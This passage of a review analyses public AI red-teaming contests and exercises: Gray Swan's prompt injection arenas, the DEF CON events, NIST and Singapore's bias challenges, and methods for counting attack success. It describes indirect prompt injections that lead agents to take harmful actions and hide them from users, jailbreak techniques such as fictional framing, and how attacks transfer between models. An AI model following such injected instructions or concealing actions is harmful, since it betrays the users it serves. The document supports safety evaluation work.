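Organisers release the tasks in waves, which keeps participants coming back and gives latecomers a chance of a prize. The 2025 challenge had four waves, starting on successive Saturdays, with new scenarios and models added during the challenge. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena opened with a trial wave of four scenarios, followed by two main waves that contained 37. The organisers left the trial wave out of the reported success rates.

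Participants type their attacks into the website and see the agent's response immediately. Gray Swan's standing rules in 2025 banned scripts and bots, so participants had to make every entry by hand. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, they could revise an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judgement. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them.

Programs judge entries first because a panel of people could not read so many in time. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, one program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by calling a particular tool with particular details. A language model then scored the agent's visible answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the answer had to score above 7 on each. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the check on actions and two used only the language model.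 Dziemian and colleagues based the threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one, so the number of successes depends partly on their judgement.

Participants who disagree with an automatic judge can appeal to a person. In the 2025 challenge, experts at UK AISI heard the appeals and helped calibrate the automatic judges. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) also served as a judge, although Gray Swan (2025) announced this only on 2 April, four days before the contest closed. Government experts are more credible referees than the developers or the host because they have no model of their own in the ranking. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* describes a smaller 2025 event, with four prizes of $250, where the company's own staff and invited experts reviewed appeals after the close.

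Participants try to do what the prizes reward. The rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* assigned $86,000, about half of the $171,800 prize pool, to the people with the most successes, in individual waves or overall. Another $45,000 was to be split equally among up to 15,000 successful attacks, and $25,800 was for $300 bonuses to the first person who broke a given model in every scenario of a wave. The remaining money was for people who found agents refusing harmless requests ($10,000) and for newcomers ($5,000). The ten best participants could also get a fast-tracked job interview at Gray Swan or UK AISI.

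Each participant could score only one success per scenario on each model, and speed settled ties. The top five participants each finished with 924 successes. That is 44 scenarios multiplied by 21 models, which suggests that they had broken nearly everything on offer and were competing only on time. The participant in fourth place won the most money, $9,262, because the other prizes had different criteria.

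The rules also required participants to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the event. Secrecy protects the models and makes the contest fair, though participants probably duplicate much of one another's work.

### Results of the two contests

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
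| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate, by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | about $2.80 | about $4.60 |

In the 2025 challenge, participants broke every model in every scenario. Attacks succeeded least often against a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering, and most often against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models were not necessarily safer. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o, yet attacks on it succeeded slightly more often (2.58% against 2.41%). Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. These two rates were calculated on a different basis from the rates for each model, so they are comparable only with each other.

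The models differed more in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and Gemini in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rates with the models' scores on a test of difficult science questions and found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31), which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.3). The developer mattered more than the science score. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better.

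Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents using ordinary tools, such as email or shopping services, 3.13% against agents operating a computer screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real working sessions, which may look more like the material developers use in safety training. If so, artificial scenarios exaggerate the danger somewhat. These rates also come from an earlier generation of models, and Fredrikson told Kahn that developers have made their models substantially more robust since the Arena opened.

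Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate, which may be the most useful result for contest planners. Dziemian concludes that more effort always produced more successes. This holds for the number of successes, but it does not show that participants kept finding new weaknesses. For several models, the count began to climb faster partway through, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective attack and were reusing it.

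### How far attacks transfer

Attacks collected in a contest on many models can also be used to measure how often attacks transfer between models. After the 2025 challenge, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With a single attack per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, nearly all the models failed in most scenarios. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

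In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each attack once against the 13 models in the contest and two others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, never worked on Opus and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time, but they worked on the more vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time. Results from the 2025 challenge had shown the same pattern, and had also shown that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

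Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that succeed against strong models exploit a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, while simpler attacks also work on weak models. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant fits this explanation, since it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models from several developers.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had originally succeeded against Opus. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to others during the contest, which would make transfer look more common than it is. A single run is also a noisy test, since many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten. But the gap between 0% and 44% is too wide for these problems to explain, and the same asymmetry appeared in two contests with different tasks.

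A successful attack on the most resistant model therefore reveals a problem in many developers' systems, while a successful attack on the weakest may reveal nothing about the strongest systems. The leaderboards in the 2025 challenge gave the same credit for both.

### What a successful attack costs

Dividing the prize money by the number of successes gives about $2.80 for the Agent Red Teaming Challenge and $4.60 for the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The Arena used newer models, allowed only indirect attacks and usually required concealment as well, so the difference does not mean that attacks became more expensive. Both contests offered about $86 in prizes for each participant.

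The full cost of a success is much higher than either figure. Prize money does not cover the staff who write scenarios and run the website, the experts who hear appeals, or the computing needed to answer 1.8 million attempts. It also covers little of the participants' time. Only 161 people won anything in the 2025 challenge, so more than nine in ten were unpaid. If each attempt took one minute, which is a guess, participants spent 30,000 hours on the contest and earned less than $6 an hour on average. Some of them presumably took part for the practice, the company or the chance of a job, and an organiser who cannot offer those things would have to pay more.

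The figures also count each success as a separate discovery, even when ten people break the same model in the same scenario with the same idea. The price of a new finding is therefore higher still, and nobody can calculate it without first deciding which attacks are really different.

### Recurring rounds and the 2026 relaunch

Dziemian and colleagues argued that a single contest soon goes out of date and planned to repeat theirs every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists a round in late 2025, another in the first quarter of 2026, and then rounds in April, June, July and August. Changing the scenarios keeps developers from preparing for known attacks but makes the rounds harder to compare. A lower success rate in a later round could mean better models, harder scenarios or less skilful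 participants. To tell these apart, organisers would have to keep some scenarios or models the same between rounds.

Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, held with the security-training company Hack The Box in November and December 2025, offered $100,000 in cash and prizes for attacks that used coding agents to get into computer networks. In August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced an online game with the same prize total (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026).

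Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Four AI developers funded the $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios came out each week until 2 November. The targets were more realistic than in the 2025 contest, when the organisers had asked companies to turn off any extra filters around their models. Reflection's report describes the new targets as agents running in the same software as in actual products. Kahn reports that every model on the public Arena now has its safeguards on. Gray Swan tests some models without safeguards in private arenas open only to vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements.

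More capable agents also make the contest riskier, because an agent that acts in unintended ways might do real damage. Gray Swan therefore runs the tests in sandboxes, closed environments that imitate real websites and computers. Its staff and outside testers first try to break out of each sandbox, and the company then watches for signs that an agent has found a way out. A human participant must direct every agent, and anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it should not is barred from that competition and later ones. The rule requiring a human operator is mainly for safety, whereas the 2025 ban on automated tools was meant to keep the contest fair.

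The new tasks are harder to set up, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. The redesigned site has practice challenges for beginners and offers training certificates. By early December 2026 Gray Swan had published no results from the October round. Reflection entered its model Beam and helped pay for the contest, but its November report gives no success rate for it.

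### Weaknesses of the format

Participants choose which models to attack, so some models receive far more attempts than others. In the 2025 challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received 118,905 attempts, while OpenAI's o3, which joined late, received 13,958. Part of the difference comes from the rules, which gave no points for a second success in the same scenario on the same model. Participants therefore had reason to leave an easy model quickly and keep trying a hard one. A model that joins late is also at a disadvantage because participants have already had weeks of practice.

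Dziemian and colleagues looked for this problem in their own data. Most models had faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. The models' ranking also changed little during the contest. These findings make the broad ranking believable, especially the gap between 0.5% and 8.5%, but give much less support for ranking two models that differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against reading any of the rates as a measure of security in real use.

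The rates also come from unusually well-informed attackers. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants knew exactly which action they had to cause, and before writing their attack they could read the whole conversation, including the agent's earlier tool use. A criminal sending a malicious email would normally have to guess most of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attempt. But real attackers can also follow up after seeing how an agent responds, which the contest did not allow, and can target thousands of agents at once.

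Prizes for quantity may do more harm than either of these problems, because they affect what people look for. Someone who has found one attack that works can earn more by repeating it across models and scenarios than by spending a week on a new idea that may fail. The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena removed duplicates before counting successes, but their method caught only exact copies, so a version with one word changed still counted separately.

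An experiment with automated attack tools suggests that a larger collection of attacks can give a weaker defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that researchers at three universities used two tools to attack the same small model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with attacks they had not seen. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four versions of the test. At worst, the copy trained on it failed in 19 of 40 tasks, while the other failed in 11. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools reusing a few ideas in different words.

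Forty tasks is a small number, and the researchers had picked ones they already knew to be weak spots. People may also get bored and drop an idea sooner than a program would. But the contests gave people a financial reason to keep reusing one idea, as the tools do, and the groups of nearly identical attacks in the data show that some did.

Organisers could pay for variety instead. The researchers described in Zorz's article built a tool that earns an extra reward whenever a working attack uses a method it has not used before. Gray Swan had already set a similar rule in one small part of the 2025 challenge, where participants who reported needless refusals had to submit examples that were meaningfully different from one another. Applying that rule to tens of thousands of attacks would be much harder, because someone would have to decide which attacks rely on the same idea.

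LLMail-Inject's extra points for harder levels are easier to administer, and an organiser could adapt them by paying more for breaking a model that few others have broken. In GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest from the mobile operators' trade association, the person with the higher share of successful submissions wins a tie. This discourages careless guessing, but it could also discourage people from submitting unusual attacks that they are not sure will work.

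## Public exercises with non-specialists

Public exercises recruit people for their knowledge of a language, a religion, a profession or the local jokes about a neighbouring province, whereas prize contests attract people who are good at breaking models. Organisers want this breadth because testers can report only the biases and falsehoods they recognise. Some public exercises also offer prizes, usually small ones.

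### The 2023 event at DEF CON

AI Village (the volunteers who run DEF CON's AI programme) and the nonprofits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the Generative Red Team Challenge at the convention in August 2023. The White House helped sponsor it. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public assessment of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the eight developers whose models visitors could test: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

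Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part in the Defcon contest. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, they had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, which left less than two and a half minutes per task for anyone who tried them all, and each winner received a graphics card. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that the tasks covered political misinformation, demographic bias and security breaches, and that one group of tasks involved making a chatbot claim to be sentient.

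The event produced more than 17,000 conversations, or about eight per person. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary of what they learned. The most successful approaches looked much like ordinary use. For example, visitors who sounded sure of their facts could get a model to agree with something false. The organisers inferred that users might do the same by accident when they mention their own opinions. They also found that models mostly matched the hostility of a user's messages without adding to it, and occasionally calmed the conversation.

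The results were much less useful for holding anyone to account. The organisers' dataset did not label the answers by developer. The systems also differed, since some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete services with extra safeguards. Employees of Google and Cohere, whose models were among those tested, co-wrote the report, and all the partners, including the companies, received it before publication. The report described its analysis as independent, but an outsider could not use it to ask a particular company what it had repaired.

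### Flaw reports at DEF CON in 2024

CSET called the next year's event "less flashy and more procedural". The organisers picked a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and asked for evidence of systematic failures. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by one of the winners, describes the aim as finding major flaws instead of one-off jailbreaks.

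*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the exercise worked. A flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. This definition required a stated purpose, so the organisers wrote a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately filled it with unachievable claims and challenged the hackers to disprove them. In each report, the hackers had to show that the failure mattered, that the evidence supported it and that it contradicted the card.

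In two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety-testing partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports and sent most back at the first reading, usually because they showed a single example of a familiar kind of failure. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not make a model look worse by submitting only its failures.

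Many hackers were used to proving a bug with one working example and resented being told that this was not enough, so on the first day the panel introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks, and by the evening the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer complained about both decisions but kept talking to the panel and learned to demonstrate systematic failures. He left with $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

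Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card seemed to endorse every common use, including legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it invented, and the panel changed the card to exclude legal advice. This mainly corrected a card written for the event, since the Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in a document that participants never saw. The panel also learned from the reports that the event's safety filter was more permissive than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse, but OLMo did not always do so.

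Judging took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small peer review, and say the event would have failed without staff helping participants in person. The panel consulted legal experts and had to check whether certain chemical formulas were dangerous. The panel coped partly because most participants were hackers who submitted similar reports. An event that attracted nurses, farmers and magistrates would find more kinds of failure, and would need judges who understood those failures.

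### A national exercise with NIST

In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence worked with NIST to run an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, co-written by several of the organisers, reports that 457 people enrolled. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers.

Participants tried to make a television guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions and a travel assistant invent facts. NIST (2025) chose these harmless failures as stand-ins for serious ones. The spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information. People need no special training to see that a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu is wrong. An application also failed if it withheld information it was supposed to give, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

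Five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, red-teamers and people using them normally, then combined annotators' judgements and testers' opinions into a risk score from 0 to 10. In its example results, one television guide scored 2.3 with fixed prompts, 3.6 with red-teamers and 4.3 with ordinary users. A meal planner showed the opposite order, with 6.3, 3.4 and 2.8. These are only examples from a pilot, but they give some reason to use all three methods, since the television guide scored as riskier in normal use than when people were trying to break it. In 111 of 741 initial judgements across the three kinds of test, annotators could not decide whether an application had broken its rules.

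The organisers also used the online round to recruit testers from its 30 highest scorers for a second exercise that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. There, two teams of testers examined office software from four developers for a US government partner that the organisers do not name. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that such exercises produce meaningful results, but it gives no success rates or examples from either exercise.

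### Singapore's challenge on cultural bias

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the technology industry, published a much fuller account of its own exercise, from recruitment to results, in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). IMDA ran the challenge with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 because most tests for bias reflected North American and Western European concerns.

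Partner institutes in nine Asian countries recruited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. In two online workshops in October, the experts gave examples of prejudice from their own countries and voted on the kinds that worried them most. Indian participants put caste first, and South Koreans added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants pointed out that prejudice about age in their country tends to favour the old. The organisers used these discussions to settle on four shared categories (gender, geography or nationality, race or religion, and social class) and a fifth for biases specific to one country.

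The experts then travelled to Singapore. A timetable from the University of Tokyo (2024), the Japanese partner, shows three and a half hours of training on 4 November, plus talks by Meta and Google. The next day, participants tested for two hours in English and two in a language of their own country. The exercise covered four models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, from the national programme AI Singapore. Each country tested three of them under code names. The code names mattered because AI Singapore was also the partner that supplied Singapore's testers.

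Participants had to write as ordinary users would. For instance, the organisers ruled out asking for a story about a woman who fails at work because women are less capable, but allowed a worried manager's question about a new colleague who might become pregnant. An exploit that needed one prompt earned three points and one that needed three prompts earned one point, because IMDA wanted short examples for a future benchmark. Teams earned bonuses for covering several categories, for finding many examples in one category and for avoiding repetition. Gray Swan's contests mostly lacked an incentive to avoid repetition.

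One participant asked the model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A Singaporean would recognise three stereotypes that a tester in California might miss.

Participants flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased, about 25 per person. A single prompt was enough in 86% of the accepted cases. An online round in December drew 308 people from seven countries, who flagged 3,104 answers, of which annotators accepted 1,887. That is about six per person over 12 days, a quarter of what the invited experts found in an afternoon. The experts had training and reserved time, so the gap is little evidence of a difference in talent, but it suggests what an organiser gains by paying for experts to travel.

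IMDA also reports that annotators accepted 67% of flagged answers in regional languages and 49% in English, and takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. The percentages are weak evidence for that because they leave out answers that participants did not flag, so they measure how often annotators agreed with participants more than how often models failed. The annotators also differed, with IMDA's staff scoring the English answers and an annotator from each country scoring the rest.

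IMDA also reports that annotation was the hardest part of the project, and that annotators disliked having to call each answer either harmful or harmless. In one case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, and a model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as bias, but many Indians would consider it sensible. Some prompts forced a choice between two groups, and the model may have picked one only because it was named first. IMDA suggests reversing the order to check.

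### The 2026 challenge

IMDA held a second challenge from 19 to 21 January 2026, this time with Terra Systems, a private technology and security company. It brought more than 80 people from 14 countries to Singapore. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), participants had three hours to make seven simulated applications reveal hidden pieces of text, first in English and then in a regional language. An IMDA manager told GovInsider (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, 2026) that the organisers had moved from models to applications because citizens have the most contact with those.

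The new design avoided many of the problems with annotation, because each participant had a unique piece of text to find and a program could check whether it was correct. But a program can check for a leaked password, not for an insulting stereotype, so the exercise gained reliable scores by dropping the question that had most needed cultural knowledge. It also recruited cybersecurity specialists alongside linguists and sociologists, and only people whom the partner institutes had nominated could take part.

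Everyone solved at least one task in each language, but only six people solved every task in both. GovInsider reports that the applications were far more secure in English. IMDA's figures, which here count all attempts, are more mixed. For one of four groups of techniques, attempts succeeded 53% of the time in regional languages and 22% in English. For another, the two rates were within one percentage point. Attempts that relied on social or cultural cues worked better in English (38%, against 26% in regional languages). A developer in the region would still be unwise to rely on English tests alone.

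### Who sets the questions and what participants are owed

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* examines what these events do for the people who take part. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, including DEF CON in 2023. One of the two organisations behind the study, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, helped host the DEF CON event, so the study draws on inside knowledge and may be more favourable than an outside study would be.

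Their main criticism is that companies invite the public too late. Participants can show how a finished system fails, but they have no say in whether anyone should build it or what it should be for. This criticism applies to the exercises described here to different degrees. NIST wrote all three of its scenarios in advance. Singapore gave participants real control by letting them choose which prejudices to test, but IMDA had already chosen bias as the subject and the models were complete.

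Singh and colleagues also ask whether the public is being protected or used. A developer gains thousands of test conversations from people it doesn't employ, while participants learn something about how these systems go wrong, which Singh and colleagues consider worthwhile in itself. They think organisers owe participants more, including an accountable response to what they find and a relationship that benefits both sides. They want testing to start from harms people meet in everyday life, and to happen early enough in development for a company to prevent them.

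They also warn against treating the public as a single group with a single interest. Election officials and people with disabilities have both tested models, but they worry about different failures, and averaging their views could hide both concerns. Choosing whom to recruit therefore means choosing whose problems count. At DEF CON in 2024, for example, most reports were about getting past safeguards, as one would expect at a hacker conference.

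### Are the exercises publicity?

Feffer and colleagues asked in the subtitle of their survey whether red-teaming was "security theater", and it is easy to suspect the 2023 event of being that. The White House backed it and famous companies took part, but each visitor had less than an hour, and the public was not told which company's model had produced which output. A company could take part and appear open without facing any specific demand afterwards.

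The organisers reply that the alternative is worse, because developers then decide behind closed doors what counts as safe and whether they have achieved it. McGregor and colleagues similarly argue that "without effective citizen testing, AI systems are tested on citizens themselves." The organisers add that large numbers of conversations help to separate common failures from rare ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, told CyberScoop that the event was about the complex ways people and the technology interact, which a company cannot study without people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* adds that public exercises help small companies that cannot afford a red team, and that involving a public body makes the work serve the public interest.

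These replies justify public testing in general more than any particular event. The example of the Singaporean prisoners shows that local knowledge can reveal a bias outsiders would miss. But *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* does not compare the public participants with a specialist team given the same models and time, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

There is modest evidence that these exercises lead to change. After the 2023 event, the organisers shared results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus (Crouse, 2023, *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*), but their summary names no law or model that changed as a result. Singapore's first challenge led IMDA to plan a benchmark and hold a second challenge, and a similar exercise was under consideration in India. The clearest case is OLMo, whose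 developers published every change they made to its model card during the event. They also received jailbreaks they had not known about and said the next versions of the model would benefit.

OLMo's developers made those changes because they were present, had agreed in advance what would count as a flaw and had the authority to rewrite the model card. But this arrangement also let them judge complaints about their own model. An organiser could reduce this conflict of interest and still get changes made by having outsiders rule on each report and requiring the developer to respond publicly.

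## Shared instructions and scoring rules

Organisers of contests and public exercises have mostly written their own instructions, counted attempts in their own way and chosen their own judges. These differences matter a great deal when comparing the safety of two models or judging whether a repair worked, but they matter little when the aim is to show that a weakness exists, because one convincing example is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Doctors would dismiss such a result, but well-known papers on jailbreaks contain the same kind of comparison.

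Two teams can compare their success rates only if they test the same version of the target, with the same access to it, and use the same definition of harm, instructions for testers, number of attempts and judge.

### The target and the definition of harm

A model's name is not enough to identify the target, because the same model can be much easier to attack in one setup than in another. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

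Outsiders have particular trouble keeping the target model fixed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, covers only open-weight models because companies often update or withdraw proprietary models without notice, and because the researchers found that sending harmful requests to those models frequently led to suspended accounts.

The definition of harm can change a result just as much. Most attacks in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had to make an agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues report the two conditions separately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the contest's figure of 8.5%. Counting harmful actions alone would have nearly doubled the reported rate.

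Researchers can also choose test requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks, one of which asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. They found no reasonable reading of the companies' rules under which answering it would be a violation. The comparison also reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, although the company bans such uses. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly break the policy, seven borderline requests and two clearly acceptable ones.

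### How instructions change the results

Michael Feffer, who led the 2024 survey of early practice, has since studied the instructions that testers receive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, which he published with colleagues in November 2026, reviews 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 were automated, and identifies thirteen dimensions on which instructions differ.

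Four of the dimensions concern the text itself: how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, whether they include examples and whether they define harm. The other nine concern the exercise around it:

- the expertise that testers need
- the target and how testers reach it
- the rules of conduct
- each tester's role
- the method of evaluation
- the required format of reports
- limits on time and queries
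- whether testers work at the same time
- incentives

Instructions and time limits varied widely between red-teaming exercises. The instructions for one exercise were to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and listed its subtypes. They ranged in length from one sentence to more than 500 words, and testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks.

To find out whether such differences matter, the researchers took five real sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, UK AISI and the South Korean university KAIST had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at one of three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the least specific version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most specific added a particular poison. An attacking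 model wrote 100 prompts from each version, refined them automatically and used them against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 remained after technical failures. A single judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every answer out of ten, with six or more counting as a success.

| Harm named in the instructions | Least specific | Intermediate | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
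| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, the intermediate level of specificity produced the fewest successes. Successes rose again at the most specific level, but only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, more detailed instructions produced fewer successes. One explanation is that models have stronger safeguards on some subjects than on others. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to about 5% when the instructions named anything more specific than the category.

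Short and long instructions had higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than those of medium length (14.9%). Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition may trigger a refusal.

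These differences are only a few percentage points each, but the instructions affected success nearly as much as the choice of target model did. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. The main patterns also held when the researchers used a leading commercial model either as the attacker or as the target.

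The evidence is strongest for specificity, because the researchers set it themselves. They did not vary length, examples or definitions independently. The five original texts differed in whether they included examples or definitions, so comparisons on those features are between a few organisations' documents, which also differ in many other ways. All the figures also depend on one judge.

The larger doubt is whether the results hold for people, since every attacker was a program. If a definition of harm lowers the success rate by making the attacking model refuse, it may not have that effect on a volunteer who has already agreed to attack a chatbot. It might even help an inexperienced tester by showing them what to look for. The researchers present the simulations as a reason to run trials with people. Until those trials are run, an organiser has little basis for removing definitions or adding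 examples in the hope of more findings.

The study gives a better reason to publish instructions, which is that readers need them to know which harms a team looked for. A team that looked only for physical harm has learned nothing about psychological harm. Where releasing the exact text would help attackers, the researchers propose describing the instructions on the thirteen dimensions instead.

### Counting attempts

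Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena chose which of their attempts to submit for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and recorded 8,648 successes. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives a success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8% and make the same models look four times as vulnerable.

Counting scenarios gives another answer. Claude Opus 4.5 gave way in 0.5% of attempts, but participants broke it at least once in 35% of the scenarios. Research papers on jailbreaks often count in this second way, scoring a harmful request as a success if any attempt at it works. The rate then depends on how many attempts the rules allow. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

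1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.5%, this gives 39% for 100 attempts and 92% for 500, with no change in the model.

The formula is useful as a warning, but it assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that attacks succeed 1% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 0.5%, but after 500 attempts at each scenario an attacker will have broken only about 50% of them. People also learn from failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, but an idea that has failed 50 times will probably fail again.

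Published success rates are lower than the formula predicts, as we would expect if scenarios differ in difficulty. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark broke through the model's defences 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

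Two systems can have the same single-attempt success rate but very different success rates over many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 under 49 settings, some of which made the answers more random. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But as randomness increased, more requests succeeded at least once in 49 attempts, because requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

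A change in the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack methods on the open-weight model Vicuna, using 50 requests. One method wraps the request in a fictional scene, and the other rewords it repeatedly. When the fictional method was allowed one response per request and the rewording method up to 25, rewording led by 64% to 32%. With a maximum of five each, the fictional method led by 66% to 16%. The change also reduced rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers ran the comparison only once.

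Much of an elaborate attack's success may come from repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests from the jailbreak comparison, unchanged, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods scored 88%, also with about 50 attempts, but the baseline was allowed only one. The two tests used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but a fair baseline needs as many attempts as the attack.

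### Automated judges and human appeals

The simplest automated judge searches an answer for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Other judges are classifiers trained on examples, or general language models given written scoring instructions. People check more carefully, but they are too slow and expensive for hundreds of thousands of answers.

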